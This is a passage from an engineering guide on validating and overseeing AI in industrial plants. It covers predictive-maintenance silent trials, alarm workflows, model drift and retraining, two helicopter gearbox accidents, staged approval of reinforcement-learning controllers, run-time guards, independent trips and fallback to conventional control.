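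The study by Poland and colleagues is the strongest evidence because it covers several factories, uses confirmed faults and tests the model on separate machines. The model beat 18 other machine-learning models at 7, 14 and 30 days, but this comparison does not show whether it beats a vibration limit or an experienced fitter. Each score comes from one training run, so nobody knows how much it would change if the researchers retrained the model.

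A model can score better on longer forecasts without being better at predicting failure. The model's F1 score rose from 76 per cent at 7 days to 80 per cent at 30 days, although the distant future should be harder to predict. A longer window is more likely to contain a failure, so a prediction of failure is more likely to be right. At 30 days, a program that always raised an alarm would have an F1 of about 43 per cent, compared with only 2 per cent in the pump fleet. The same effect may explain part of the improvement that Mahamadou Saley and colleagues found when they lengthened the window from 3 hours to 24.

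Output efficiency at the nine factories also rose, from 78 to 90 per cent, over the two years in which the company introduced the system. Poland and colleagues do not credit the model with this rise, because the company changed its maintenance schedules and production processes over the same period and had no comparable factories without the system. Any supplier that quotes a similar improvement should be able to say what happened at sites without the product.

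### The silent trial

The final test runs on the owner's machines. The supplier freezes the model, and the system stores each forecast with the time it was made. Planners work as usual without seeing the forecasts, so the model cannot influence the repairs that will later serve as evidence. One engineer outside the planning team should see the forecasts and be able to warn the planners if a predicted failure could hurt someone.

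The trial has to last until enough failures have occurred to estimate the model's detection rate. If the fleet has 20 failures in a month and the model catches 18, its true detection rate could plausibly be from 70 to 97 per cent. After six months, with 108 caught out of 120, the range narrows to 83 to 94 per cent. A site with two failures a year can learn little from a silent trial except how many false alarms to expect.

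The owner should then compare the model with current practice, failure by failure. Suppose the monthly vibration rounds catch 12 of 20 failures and the model catches 18, but the two that the model misses are among the 12. The rounds and the model together would catch all 20, and cancelling the rounds would let through two failures that the plant used to prevent.

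## Turning predictions into maintenance and keeping the model valid

A forecast prevents a failure only if someone acts on it in time. After the silent trial, the owner has to decide who handles each alarm and how staff will notice when the model stops being accurate. Official investigations of two helicopter accidents show how warnings can go wrong even with good equipment and staff.

### From an alarm to a work order

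Suppose the model forecasts that the bearing on the reactor's cooling pump will fail in 30 days, with a range of 18 to 42. The plant needs 14 days to obtain a bearing and schedule the job. To be ready for a failure on day 18, staff have 18 − 14 = 4 days to confirm or dismiss the alarm. The alarm should display that deadline, because a planner who clears the queue once a week could miss it.

| Day | Who acts | What they do |
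|---|---|---|
| 0 | Reliability engineer | Receives the alarm; checks that the sensor works and that nobody has just repaired the pump |
| 1 | Fitter | Measures vibration and temperature with hand-held instruments |
| 2 to 3 | Both | Compare the results with the pump's history; measure again if the fitter and the model disagree |
| 4 | Maintenance planner | Orders the bearing and issues the work order, or records the dismissal |

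Confirming an alarm requires a measurement from a sensor other than the one that raised it. CISA and its partners recommend training staff to check AI output against their own senses and against separate vibration, temperature or voltage readings. A normal reading from a hand-held instrument doesn't prove that a bearing is healthy, because the instrument may miss early damage.

Dismissing an alarm should be harder than accepting it. Any fitter, operator or planner should be able to ask for an earlier repair. To dismiss an alarm on this pump, two people, one of them a safety engineer, should have to agree, give a written reason and set a date for the next check. If nobody has decided by day 4, the repair should go ahead. For a pump whose failure would harm nobody, the planner can decide alone.

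### More alarms than staff can check

Under ISA-18.2, the main US standard on alarm management, about one alarm every ten minutes is acceptable for one operator, and about two is the most an operator can manage. More than ten in ten minutes is an alarm flood, in which operators are likely to miss something important.

These rates apply to control-room alarms, which the standard reserves for conditions that need a timely response from the operator. A bearing forecast that allows four days for checking belongs in the maintenance queue instead. Many predictors run once a day and deliver all their warnings together. If fifteen forecasts reach the operator's screen at six in the morning, they cause an alarm flood, even if the average rate for the day looks acceptable.

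Working hours limit how many alarms a maintenance team can check. The model for 2,000 pumps raised 117 alarms a month, or about four a day. If each check takes two hours, the checks fill one fitter's shift. When alarms exceed the available hours, staff should first check the machines whose failure would have the worst consequences, and look for a common cause, such as a batch of new sensors. Raising the alarm threshold also shortens the queue, but it increases missed failures, so it needs the same approval as any other change to the model.

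### Over-reliance and loss of skill

CISA and its partners warn that staff who depend on AI may miss what the AI misses and may lose the skill to run equipment without it. They offer no data from plants, but there is evidence from other fields.

In flight-simulator experiments published in 1993, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh asked people to watch an automatic monitoring system while doing other tasks. People whose system had been consistently reliable missed more of its failures than people whose system had varied in reliability. People with no other tasks caught the failures well, but maintenance planners normally have many other tasks.

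Evidence on lost skill comes from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues reported in 2025 that doctors at four Polish centres found precancerous growths in 28 per cent of colonoscopies done without AI before the centres introduced it, and in 22 per cent of those done without it afterwards. The study was observational, so a change in patients or workload may explain part of the fall.

A plant can measure both effects. Fitters could continue the manual vibration rounds on a sample of machines without seeing the forecasts, and the owner could compare their results from year to year. The reliability engineer could also add a few known false alarms to the queue and count how many the fitters reject. That test is unsuitable for equipment where an unnecessary repair is dangerous.

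### G-REDL, 2009

On 1 April 2009 a Super Puma helicopter, registration G-REDL, was carrying 14 passengers and two pilots from a North Sea oil platform to Aberdeen when its main rotor gearbox broke up. The rotor separated, and everyone on board died. The official UK investigation, *Report on the accident to Aerospatiale (Eurocopter) AS332 L2 Super Puma* (Jarvis and Sleight, 2011), traced the failure to a fatigue crack in one of eight planet gears, which circle a central gear and help reduce the engines' speed to that of the rotor.

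The helicopter had monitoring for vibration and for metal debris, and the manufacturer relied mainly on the debris monitoring. Eighteen vibration sensors fed a health and usage monitoring system, but one sensor covered both stages of planet gears and could not distinguish individual gears. Of the 98 vibration indicators for that part of the gearbox, 18 had alarm limits, and none of those 18 indicators covered a bearing. A magnetic detector gave a warning when a metal particle of about 2.3 millimetres or more bridged its contacts for 15 seconds. The warning did not appear in the cockpit, so engineers saw it only after downloading the flight data.

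The detector recorded its first warning on 24 March, eight days before the accident, and had recorded 667 by the end of that day. The data card had not closed properly, probably because it was full, so the ground software showed no alerts and nobody saw the warnings. On 25 March the card worked and the engineers noticed a warning. They found no particle at their first inspection, but later that day they found one measuring 2.88 by 0.8 millimetres.

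The procedure in the maintenance manual was to open the planet-gear section and collect any particles from the magnets inside, but the engineers did not consult it. The software was also showing an abnormal vibration trend on a different gear, which made the problem look complex, so they phoned the manufacturer. A specialist there thought the particles came from another part of the gearbox. He recommended some checks by email and said the helicopter could fly the next morning if they found nothing abnormal. The engineers assumed that the email listed everything they had to do.

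They had already planned to replace the gearbox. After examining the particle by eye, they decided it was silver or cadmium plating, which the instructions described as unimportant, and cancelled the replacement. They inspected the detectors repeatedly over the following days and found nothing more. The gear broke 36 flying hours after they found the particle, which laboratory tests later matched to that gear.

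Identifying the metal correctly might not have been enough, because the instructions for a steel particle of that size required 25 flying hours of close monitoring, similar to what the engineers did anyway. Opening the gearbox offered a better chance, although Jarvis and Sleight say only that the magnets may have held more particles.

The vibration trend that had drawn the engineers' attention was a false alarm, which the manufacturer later traced to an anomaly in the ground software. Jarvis and Sleight think the engineers would probably have followed the manual if they had found only the particle.

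### LN-OJF, 2016

On 29 April 2016 a later version of the helicopter, registration LN-OJF, lost its main rotor near Turøy in Norway, killing all 13 people on board. The Accident Investigation Board Norway (AIBN) found a fatigue fracture in the same kind of planet gear. The crack began at a tiny pit on the bearing surface and grew underneath it, shedding little metal, according to its *Report on the air accident near Turøy, Øygarden municipality, Hordaland county, Norway* (2018).

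This time, the mechanics had no warning that they could have misread. They found no metal on the detectors during the 260 hours that the gearbox flew in this helicopter, and the vibration data showed no abnormal trend. AIBN found no evidence that the operator's maintenance contributed to the accident. It concluded that the vibration system could not detect this kind of fracture, and that the debris system detected only 12 per cent of particles from the planet-gear section.

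A low detection rate matters less when a failing part sheds a lot of metal. If each particle had an independent 12 per cent chance of detection, the system would have a 98 per cent chance of detecting at least one of 30 particles, but only a 32 per cent chance of detecting at least one of three. The manufacturer had assumed that a damaged bearing would shed enough metal for staff to notice before the gear broke.

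After the G-REDL accident, the manufacturer tightened inspections and removed the gearbox's internal magnets, which had kept particles away from one of the detectors. The manufacturer and the European regulator considered these changes adequate, but nobody fully examined how well the detectors worked until after the second accident. AIBN then recommended a rule requiring gearboxes to be designed so that no internal failure could cause a catastrophe, because an effective warning system might be impossible.

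### What the accidents teach about machine learning

The monitoring on both helicopters used fixed calculations, alarm limits and magnets, not machine learning, and people made every decision. The accidents therefore provide no evidence about how often AI forecasts fail or how much engineers trust them.

After the G-REDL accident, GE Aviation re-analysed the helicopter's vibration data with a model of normal behaviour built from data on a whole fleet. The UK regulator had described a planned system of this type as artificial intelligence, according to FlightGlobal's *UK CAA awards R&D contract intended to bring significant improvements*. The method had outperformed ordinary alarm limits in trials, but it found no sign of the failing gear, probably because the vibration indicators contained no usable trace of the damage. In that case, a better model would not have helped.

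That result applies to one gear in one gearbox. Jarvis and Sleight report that vibration monitoring works well on the tail-rotor drive shaft, where the sensors sit close to the bearings. A system could detect 90 per cent of all failures and still miss every case of the most dangerous one, so an owner should ask a supplier which failure modes the sensors can detect, and for evidence on each.

G-REDL also shows why plants need written rules for turning an alarm into a work order. Even with an excellent predictor, a plant could make the same mistakes with the data download, the telephone call and the cancelled repair.

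### Whether explanations help technicians

An explanation shows which measurements contributed most to an alarm. CISA and its partners advise operators to ask for explanations, but call it an "open question" whether current techniques are adequate for OT. Caution is reasonable because an explanation can correctly describe how the model produced an alarm even when the machine is healthy.

Suppose an alarm on the pump comes with the note "mainly due to vibration at the outer bearing". A loose sensor on a healthy bearing will produce the same note as real damage. The fitter finds the error by taking a separate reading, and the explanation helps only by showing where to take it. The G-REDL engineers knew which gear had the abnormal trend, and that information still misled them. Explanations also don't help with missed failures, because there is no alarm to explain.

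Technicians may get more help from plain facts beside the alarm, such as the age of the data, recent repairs, sensor changes and readings from similar machines. An owner can test any such explanation by giving two groups of technicians the same 50 past alarms, 40 false and 10 real, and showing the explanation to only one group. If that group rejects 30 false alarms and the other rejects 20, this would suggest the explanation helps, but if it also rejects three real alarms instead of one, the explanation may have made its members too confident.

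### How a good model becomes inaccurate

Drift is a change in the equipment, sensors or process that makes a trained model less accurate. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 publications, distinguishes data drift, where the inputs change, from concept drift, where the same inputs should lead to a different prediction.

New parts can cause either. The two helicopter types used planet-gear bearings from two suppliers, and both designs met the manufacturer's specification. One design had higher contact stress, and its bearings shed metal more often in service. A model trained on one supplier's bearings could misjudge the other's, and a stores system that gives both the same part number would hide the reason.

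Moving a sensor can be just as disruptive. In 2007 the helicopter manufacturer moved the sensor that monitored the first stage of planet gears. A software update was supposed to switch the analysis to another sensor, but it did so only for the gears, not their bearings. The system kept calculating bearing indicators from a sensor in the wrong place until the error was corrected in July 2009. This error did not cause the G-REDL accident, because the gear that broke was in the second stage. But it shows that invalid data can look normal for a long time.

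A change in production alters the load. If the plant runs the cooling pump faster for a new product, vibration may rise even though the bearing is healthy, or the bearing may wear out sooner than the model predicts. The later helicopter put more load on its gearbox, so the manufacturer cut the planet gear's operating time from 6,600 hours to 4,400. A model cannot make a similar correction unless it receives the load as an input.

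A small shift can have a large effect. Suppose a company checks 2,000 machines once a day and raises an alarm when vibration is more than three standard deviations above normal. (The standard deviation measures the usual spread of readings.) If healthy readings follow a bell curve, 0.135 per cent of them exceed the limit by chance, which gives

2,000 × 0.00135 = 2.7 false alarms a day.

The company then fits new sensors that read one standard deviation too high. The limit is now only two standard deviations above the average reading, and the number rises to

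2,000 × 0.02275 = 45.5 false alarms a day.

If each check takes two hours, the work grows from about 5 hours a day to 91, or more than 11 fitters' shifts, even though the machines have not changed. An error in the other direction is more dangerous. The last column below covers a fault that raises vibration by four standard deviations.

| Sensor error | False alarms a day | Chance that one daily check flags the fault |
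|---|---|---|
| None | 2.7 | 84% |
| Reads one standard deviation high | 45.5 | 98% |
| Reads one standard deviation low | 0.06 | 50% |

Staff would soon complain about 45 alarms a day, but they may welcome one every 16 days. (An intruder who alters readings could produce the same silence on purpose.)

### Monitoring the model

The simplest check for drift is to count alarms. If the company expects 2.7 false alarms a day and they occur independently, nine or more will occur on about one day in 500. When that happens, someone should check the sensors before fitters start opening machines. The probability of three consecutive days with no alarms is about 1 in 3,300, so that should prompt a check too.

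Each group of similar machines should also have its own count. If only 100 of the 2,000 machines receive the new sensors, the total rises from 2.7 to about 5 a day, which is easy to miss. The count for those 100 machines rises from about 1 to 16 a week.

Naveed and colleagues explain that engineers use drift as a substitute for accuracy because the true outcomes are often unavailable while the model runs. Drift is an imperfect substitute because a new product might shift every reading without making the forecasts worse, and a new type of bearing might fail sooner with no change in vibration beforehand. Only outcomes can show whether the forecasts are still accurate, so the workshop should keep reporting what it finds in removed parts for as long as the model is in use.

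The helicopter industry neglected this step. At the time of the G-REDL accident, operators had no formal process for learning what the workshop had found inside a gearbox they had removed. AIBN later discovered that fewer than 10 per cent of the planet gears had reached their intended operating time before inspectors rejected them. The manufacturer did not systematically examine the rejected gears, so nobody knows whether any contained the kind of hidden cracks that destroyed LN-OJF.

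### Retraining as an engineering change

CISA and its partners recommend continuously updating models with new plant data. That advice needs limits, because the evidence for the old version does not fully carry over to a retrained one. The owner should handle each new version as a controlled engineering change:

- State the reason, such as new sensors or a missed failure.
- Fix the training data, and remove periods when sensors were faulty.
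- Test the new version on machines left out of training, and on every past failure that the old version caught.
- Run both versions side by side and investigate where they disagree.
- Obtain approval from the maintenance manager and, where a missed failure could hurt someone, from a safety engineer.
- Keep the old version ready to restore, and tell the fitters what has changed.

Successful repairs can easily lead to mislabelled training data. The 18 pumps that the model correctly flagged received new bearings and did not fail. If the developer labels them as healthy, the next version learns to ignore the warning signs that prompted the repairs.

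The other error is to keep updating what counts as normal. Suppose the software recalculates each machine's average vibration every month, and a worn bearing's vibration rises by half a standard deviation a month. Each month's readings are only slightly above the previous month's average, so they rarely reach the limit. After a year the bearing vibrates six standard deviations above its original level. The software should therefore also compare each machine with a fixed baseline from when its bearing was new.

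### Withdrawing the model

CISA and its partners advise owners to set thresholds for returning to non-AI systems. Staff should agree on these before the model goes into use, when nobody yet has a reason to defend it. For the pumps, the owner could suspend forecasts if:

- the model misses a failure that could have injured someone, until engineers can explain why
- the alarm count stays outside its expected range for a week without a known cause
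- fitters install a part or sensor, or operators introduce a running condition, that the tests did not cover
- the supplier changes the model without approval
- forecasts arrive later than the agreed limit.

A plant can suspend the model for one group of machines and keep using it for the rest. This works only if the plant can still do the maintenance it did before it had the model. At 15 minutes a machine, monthly vibration rounds on 2,000 machines take 500 hours a month, or the time of about four people. If the company has moved those people to other jobs, it will be under pressure to keep using a model it no longer trusts.

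Returning to fixed intervals also creates a backlog. Suppose the company used to replace bearings every 12 months, and under the model their ages now range evenly from new to 24 months. When the company withdraws the model, half the machines, 1,000 in all, are overdue. At ten replacements a day, fitters need 100 working days to catch up, so they should start with the machines whose failure could injure someone and inspect the others until they can get to them.

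Some failures develop too quickly for a fixed interval. The cracks in LN-OJF's gear grew in at most 260 flying hours, while the gear's operating limit was 4,400 hours. A plant with a similar failure mode and no working forecast needs another protection, such as an automatic trip, or should stop the machine.

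## Testing and limiting AI that controls a process

A plant that suspends a maintenance forecast has days or weeks to go back to inspections, but staff may have only minutes to take over from AI that controls the process itself. The owner therefore has to limit what that AI can do, and check that the fallback works, before switching the AI on.

Suppose the reactor draws solvent from a feed tank with a cross-section of 10 square metres, and the tank's level must stay below 3.5 metres. Solvent normally flows out at 400 litres a minute. Once a minute, an AI controller sets the inlet flow between zero and 700 litres a minute. It is designed to do most of the filling when electricity for the pumps is cheap.

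### Why a controller needs different evidence

Each command the AI sends changes the tank's level, which is the AI's next input. If the AI lets the tank get too full, it may also handle that unfamiliar level badly.

Old records are therefore weak evidence of how an AI controller will perform, because they show what followed the old controller's commands, not what would have followed the AI's. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes this problem at two cooling plants, where DeepMind and Google worked with the building-management supplier Trane. The existing rules had kept many settings constant throughout the records, so the neural networks learned to predict energy use from the sensor readings and often ignored the settings that the controller had to choose.

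The team found the fault, which ordinary accuracy scores had not revealed, by changing one setting at a time, such as moving the chilled-water temperature by 0.5°F. They compared each predicted effect with what they expected from engineering knowledge and past data. An assessor can ask any supplier for the same test.

Errors can also accumulate. The tank's AI makes 1,440 decisions a day, so if one in 1,000 is wrong, it makes more than one error a day. Most of these do little harm, because the next command can correct them a minute later. A small error repeated in the same direction is more dangerous. If the AI overestimates the outflow by 5 litres a minute and doesn't respond properly to the rising level, the tank gains 72 centimetres in a day.

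Delays can make a good controller unstable. Suppose a controller corrects 80 per cent of the error it measures in each cycle, and the level starts 10 centimetres too high. With current readings, the error falls to 2 centimetres and then to 0.4. If every reading is two cycles old, the controller keeps correcting an error it has already removed. The level is 16 centimetres too low after four cycles, 22 too high after eight and 32 too low after 13. CISA and its partners warn that a cloud connection can add delay, and that timing matters more when the AI takes part in control.

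The agencies also advise owners to limit AI's active control when no human is in the loop. Nobody can usefully check 1,440 commands a day, so for a controller this fast the advice has to mean that people set the limits, watch the process and can take over.

### How learned controllers differ from conventional ones

Most conventional loops use a PID controller, named after its proportional, integral and derivative terms:

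command = K₁ × current error + K₂ × accumulated error + K₃ × rate of change of the error.

An engineer tunes the three constants and can usually predict how each will affect the tank.

Model-predictive control uses a model of the process to predict the results of various sequences of commands. In each cycle, the software picks the sequence that best meets its objective while keeping the process within its limits, applies only the first command and then plans again. The model may be built with machine learning. *Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2019) describes a data-centre cooling system that learned a simple linear model by making random but safe changes to fans and water valves.

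In reinforcement learning, the software learns from a score called the reward. It tries to maximise

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …,

where each r is the reward after one step and γ, the discount factor, reduces the weight of later rewards. The choice of γ can change the behaviour completely. For the tank, a saving 12 hours ahead is 720 steps away. With γ = 0.999 it counts for 49 per cent of its value, but with γ = 0.99 it counts for less than a thousandth, so the AI would have almost no reason to plan for cheap electricity at night.

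A reward can discourage a dangerous state but doesn't forbid it. Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained a controller for the fans and valves that cool a server room. Their reward subtracts a weighted penalty for each temperature T above or near its limit L:

ln(1 + e^(T − L)).

The temperature penalty is 0.69 at the limit and 2.13 at two degrees above it. Fan power rises with the cube of fan speed, so slowing the fans by 10 per cent saves 27 per cent of their power. If the weights are badly chosen, this saving could outweigh the penalty for an overheated aisle. The assessor should ask which limits the software enforces and which are only penalties.

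Luo and colleagues' software generated about 100,000 candidate commands every five minutes, all within 59 limits on the commands themselves. Neural networks then predicted each candidate's energy use and its effect on 24 other measured quantities that also had limits. For example, if the water had to stay below 8°C and the networks predicted a mean of 7.8°C with a standard deviation of 0.3°C, the software could add the two to get 8.1°C and discard the command. It then chose among the remaining commands mainly by energy use. The 59 limits on commands always held, but the other 24 held only when the predictions were accurate enough.

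Suppliers and researchers sometimes disagree about what counts as reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) includes the two Trane sites but leaves out Google's data centres because no public primary source establishes the type of controller. Luo and colleagues describe their algorithm as similar to the one in Google's data centres. An assessor has to test the learned predictions whichever label is used.

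### Six stages of approval

CISA and its partners recommend testing first on test equipment, then on more realistic systems outside production, and only after that in the plant. The Japanese automation company Yokogawa (2022) describes a more detailed sequence from its trial with the chemical manufacturer JSR. The six stages below combine these approaches, with illustrative conditions for the feed tank.

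| Stage | What the AI can affect | Test | Stop if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | A computer model of the tank | Thousands of starting levels, with failed sensors, a blocked outlet and late data | The level passes 3.5 m in any run with the guard on |
| Hardware in the loop | A real PLC connected to a simulated tank | Units, timing, lost messages and the switch to the old controller | A late or missing command does not trigger the switch |
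| Silent operation | Nothing | Four weeks of live data beside the existing controller | Engineers cannot explain a large disagreement between the two |
| Advisory use | Operators' decisions | Operators accept or reject each suggestion and record why | Operators reject a suggestion as unsafe, or accept a planted error |
| Bounded control | The inlet, while the level is between 1.5 and 2.5 m | Alternate days with the existing controller | The independent trip operates, or the guard steps in more often than agreed |
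| Wider control | The inlet, over a larger range | One change at a time, each with its own trial | Any earlier stop condition occurs, or someone changes the model or the tank |

After a stop, the AI returns to an earlier stage until engineers have found and fixed the cause.

In simulation, testers can cause faults that nobody would risk in a real plant. They should run the controller with the guard off as well as on, because a good guard can hide the controller's mistakes. They should also vary the simulator, for example by making the valve pass 10 per cent more liquid than its data sheet states. A controller that works only with the exact model it was trained on is likely to fail on the real tank.

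Hardware-in-the-loop testing reveals mistakes in the connection between the AI and the PLC. Suppose the AI requests a flow of 500 litres a minute, but the PLC expects cubic metres an hour. The AI should send 30. If it sends 500, the PLC opens the valve fully. CISA and its partners note that virtual controllers can speed up testing where physical effects don't need modelling.

Silent operation works like a predictor's silent trial, with the existing controller running the tank. JSR and Yokogawa first tested their model against past data and checked what it would have done when problems occurred. They then gave it live data and asked experienced operators whether its instructions were satisfactory. Because the AI's instructions have no effect at this stage, the test cannot show how it responds to the results of its own actions.

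In advisory use, the AI recommends actions and operators carry them out, which tests those results at human speed. Google ran its data-centre cooling this way from 2016. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that operators found the recommendations took too much effort to carry out and asked whether the system could do so itself. That effort is a good reason to want automatic control, but it doesn't show that the AI is ready for it. The planted errors in the table test whether operators rely too much on the AI, as known false alarms do in a maintenance queue. These errors should be obvious to a careful operator, and a supervisor must be ready to stop them before they reach the valve.

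For bounded control, the owner can base the AI's range on the time people need to respond. If the outlet blocks while the inlet is fully open, an inflow of 700 litres a minute raises the level by 7 centimetres a minute. From 2.5 metres, operators have about 14 minutes before the level reaches 3.5 metres. If the owner lets the AI work up to 3.3 metres, operators have less than three minutes. Above 3.3 metres, the owner can no longer count on an operator, and safety depends on the guard and the independent trip.

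A narrow operating range usually reduces the benefit. Gamble and Gao acknowledge this trade-off at Google, where the developers restricted the system at first and planned to expand its range later. The JSR project lasted 18 months, but the AI controlled the column for only 35 days.

### Results from real deployments

The newest large deployment is at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. In October, Yokogawa (2025) announced that several reinforcement-learning agents were directly controlling acid gas removal, the process that strips hydrogen sulphide and carbon dioxide from natural gas. Trade publications repeated the announcement. Cook (2025) gives the savings, and Hydrocarbon Engineering's *Aramco and Yokogawa announce major AI milestone* describes a three-phase introduction, with a detailed evaluation still under way.

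*The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) examines why an AI did worse in a three-day trial at the Technical University of Darmstadt's research factory than in simulation. By contrast, Yokogawa (2023) reports that its customer formally adopted the AI at JSR's plant, now part of ENEOS Materials, after almost a year of use.

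| System | Design and duration | Reported result | Who reports it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google data centres | Direct control, nine months of results | Efficiency gain over past performance rose from 12% to about 30% | Developer (Gamble and Gao) |
| Two commercial cooling plants | Alternate days with existing rules, three months at each site | 9% and 13% less energy | Developers and supplier (Luo and colleagues) |
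| Commercial data centre | Control of air-cooling units, 2,000 hours in total | 14–21% less cooling energy, no limit broken | Developers, in conference proceedings (Zhan and colleagues) |
| Darmstadt heating network | Comparison with existing rules, three days | Higher cost and a less reliable supply temperature | University researchers (Lademann and colleagues) |
| JSR/ENEOS distillation column | 35 days, then almost a year in total | 40% less steam than manual control | Vendor and customer only (Yokogawa) |
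| Fadhili gas plant | Several agents, introduced in three phases | 10–15% less amine and steam, about 5% less power | Vendor only, repeated by the trade press (Cook) |

The trial by Luo and colleagues has the strongest design. The AI and Trane's rules controlled each site on alternate days, so both operated under similar weather and building use. The researchers discarded the two hours after each handover, when the previous controller could still be affecting the result, and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads. Trane had also tuned its rules for the project, which made them harder to beat. The savings were smaller in hot weather and under heavy load, probably because the controller has fewer choices when equipment is near its maximum output.

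Operators of hazardous plants should be careful about copying this method. The team retrained the AI every day, so the trial tested a series of controllers, and no single version was tested for three months. Both the AI and the old rules sometimes broke the limits on measured quantities, partly because some limits were too tight. The team revised those limits with Trane. Breaking a limit occasionally may be acceptable when it affects the comfort of people in a shopping centre, but not when it is a pressure limit on a reactor.

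Google's figures are harder to interpret. The baseline is the data centres' own past performance, so changes in equipment or computing load may explain part of the gain. The earlier advisory system saved around 40 per cent of cooling energy, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018). *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) recounts critics' objections that this claim lacked peer review and reproducibility. It also describes classical gradient-based optimisation as notably absent from research on data-centre cooling. Other systematic optimisation methods may therefore achieve some of the same savings without reinforcement learning.

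Zhan and colleagues compared their method with others on a test installation of 22 servers and one cooling unit, because overheating is unacceptable in a production data centre. By the rule of three, a system that runs for 2,000 hours without breaking a limit could still break one about 13 times a year in continuous use.

The Darmstadt trial shows how a simulation can mislead. The heating network has two engines that produce heat and electricity, a boiler and a heat store. In 90 simulated days, the AI cut operating costs from 8.8 to 7.2 cents per kilowatt-hour. In three days on the real network, costs with the AI were 8.6 cents per kilowatt-hour, compared with 8.3 under the existing rules. The supply temperature fell short of its target by 3.5 degrees with the AI, compared with 1.1 under the rules. The simulator had passed a reasonable check, with energy totals within 6 per cent of measurements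 over two days, but a model can match the totals and still be wrong about when the temperature rises and falls.

The AI's behaviour in Darmstadt was also strange. It kept switching the heat store between charging and discharging, left one engine off throughout, and did not take advantage of changing electricity prices. Lademann and colleagues suspect that the causes were the lack of price and demand forecasts, the weights in the reward and the discount factor. Three days is too short to rank the controllers reliably, especially because the two real runs began from different temperatures. Even so, a supplier that offers only simulated savings should have to explain why its system would avoid the same gap.

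The chemical-plant results involve harder processes but have less evidence behind them. JSR's column uses waste heat to separate two substances with similar boiling points, while rain and snow disturb the temperature. Operators had set the valves by hand because, according to Yokogawa, neither PID nor more advanced conventional control could control the process. The 40 per cent steam saving is therefore measured against manual operation. Yokogawa also reports that control stayed stable when the outdoor temperature changed by about 40°C, and that the same model still gave stable control after the plant was modified.

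These claims are plausible, but nobody independent of the vendor and the customer has confirmed them. A customer that kept the system after a year presumably found it useful. A buyer should ask how often operators or interlocks took over, because a saving in steam does not show how often the AI came close to a limit. At Fadhili, where the gas can contain toxic hydrogen sulphide, the number of takeovers matters more than the amine saving. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (2024) lists another deployment, on four gas turbines, that aims to lower nitrogen-oxide emissions.

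### How a run-time guard works

The tank's run-time guard checks each AI command before it reaches the inlet valve. Its rule is that the level may rise no faster than 0.05 per minute times the remaining height:

permitted rise = 0.05 × (3.5 − level).

Engineers call this kind of rule a control barrier function. Suppose the level is 3.3 metres and the AI asks for the maximum inlet flow. The guard takes these steps:

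1. It reads the level and checks that the reading is recent and physically possible.
2. It calculates the remaining height: 3.5 − 3.3 = 0.2 metres.
3. It calculates the permitted rise: 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01 metres a minute.
4. It converts the rise to a flow. Over 10 square metres, 0.01 metres a minute is 100 litres a minute more than the outlet takes, so the inlet may supply 400 + 100 = 500 litres a minute.
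5. It replaces the AI's request for 700 litres a minute with 500, and records the change.

If the AI's command had been 450, the guard would have passed it unchanged. As the tank fills, the permitted rise shrinks. If the AI's command stays at the maximum, the level reaches about 3.43 metres after 20 minutes and approaches 3.5 without passing it. This works only if the guard runs often enough. At one check a minute, the level can rise by at most 5 per cent of the remaining height between checks, but at one check every 30 minutes it could pass 3.5 metres.

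The guard also needs time to act. If the outlet blocks while the inlet supplies 500 litres a minute, the level rises by 5 centimetres a minute and would reach the limit in four minutes. At the next check the guard would cut the inlet to 100 litres a minute. If the valve takes five minutes to respond, the level passes the limit even though the guard calculated correctly. An assessor should test the guard with the real valve, responding at its slowest.

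A guard works only if a safe command exists. Closing the inlet stops the tank from filling, but a runaway chemical reaction may reach a point where cooling can no longer stop it. The guard has to act well before then, and finding that point requires knowledge of the chemistry.

Limits can also conflict. Luo and colleagues found that their 59 limits on commands sometimes ruled out every command, so engineers had to work out with the site's managers which limits were necessary. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* notes that control at those sites returns to the existing rules when the AI has no safe action. A plant should decide in advance which limits take priority and test the limits in combination.

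### Why the tank still needs an independent trip

Now suppose the level sensor reads 0.3 metres low. The true level is 3.3 metres, but the guard receives 3.0 and calculates

0.05 × (3.5 − 3.0) = 0.025 metres a minute,

two and a half times the correct figure. It lets the inlet supply 650 litres a minute instead of 500. The level passes 3.5 metres after about 10 minutes, while the operator's screen shows 3.2. If the rim is at 3.7 metres, solvent spills after about half an hour.

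The program has no fault in this case, and neither more testing of the AI nor a more careful review of the guard would prevent the spill. The owner could set the guard's limit 0.3 metres lower, but this would give up 3 cubic metres of storage and protect only against errors of up to 0.3 metres.

A trip with its own level sensor and shut-off valve is better protection. If the trip closes the inlet when the true level reaches 3.5 metres, the sensor error causes a short stoppage. In practice the trip should act at a slightly lower level, because the valve takes time to close. The trip needs a separate valve because the ordinary inlet valve may have stuck. The owner should use the hazard analysis to set how reliable the trip must be, and should not count the guard as protection if it shares a sensor with the controller.

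The guard is still needed even with a trip. Without a guard, a poor controller might cause a trip every week, and each demand is another chance for the trip to fail. Frequent trips also stop production, which gives staff a reason to bypass them. A rise in replaced commands in the guard's record can also show, before the trip ever operates, that the AI is getting worse.

### Returning to the old controller

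Fallback control means returning the process to a conventional controller or to manual operation. Google's system can do this automatically if the AI breaks a safety limit, and operators can leave AI control whenever they choose. Gamble and Gao list smooth transfer as a separate safety mechanism because a sudden change in the equipment can itself disturb the process.

A PID controller left running in the background can cause such a change. While the AI holds the level at 3 metres, a PID controller with a set point of 2 metres keeps adding up an error it cannot correct. When it takes over, it may close the inlet completely and keep it closed for too long. Engineers usually prevent this by making the idle controller track the actual valve position, so that it starts from that position when it takes over.

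The old controller must also be able to recover from whatever state the AI leaves the process in. If tests show that it can handle a blocked outlet when the level is 2.8 metres but not when it is 3.3, the AI should hand over before the level passes 2.8. Testers can check for recovery in simulation by switching controllers at thousands of random moments, and then repeat the worst cases with the real PLC.

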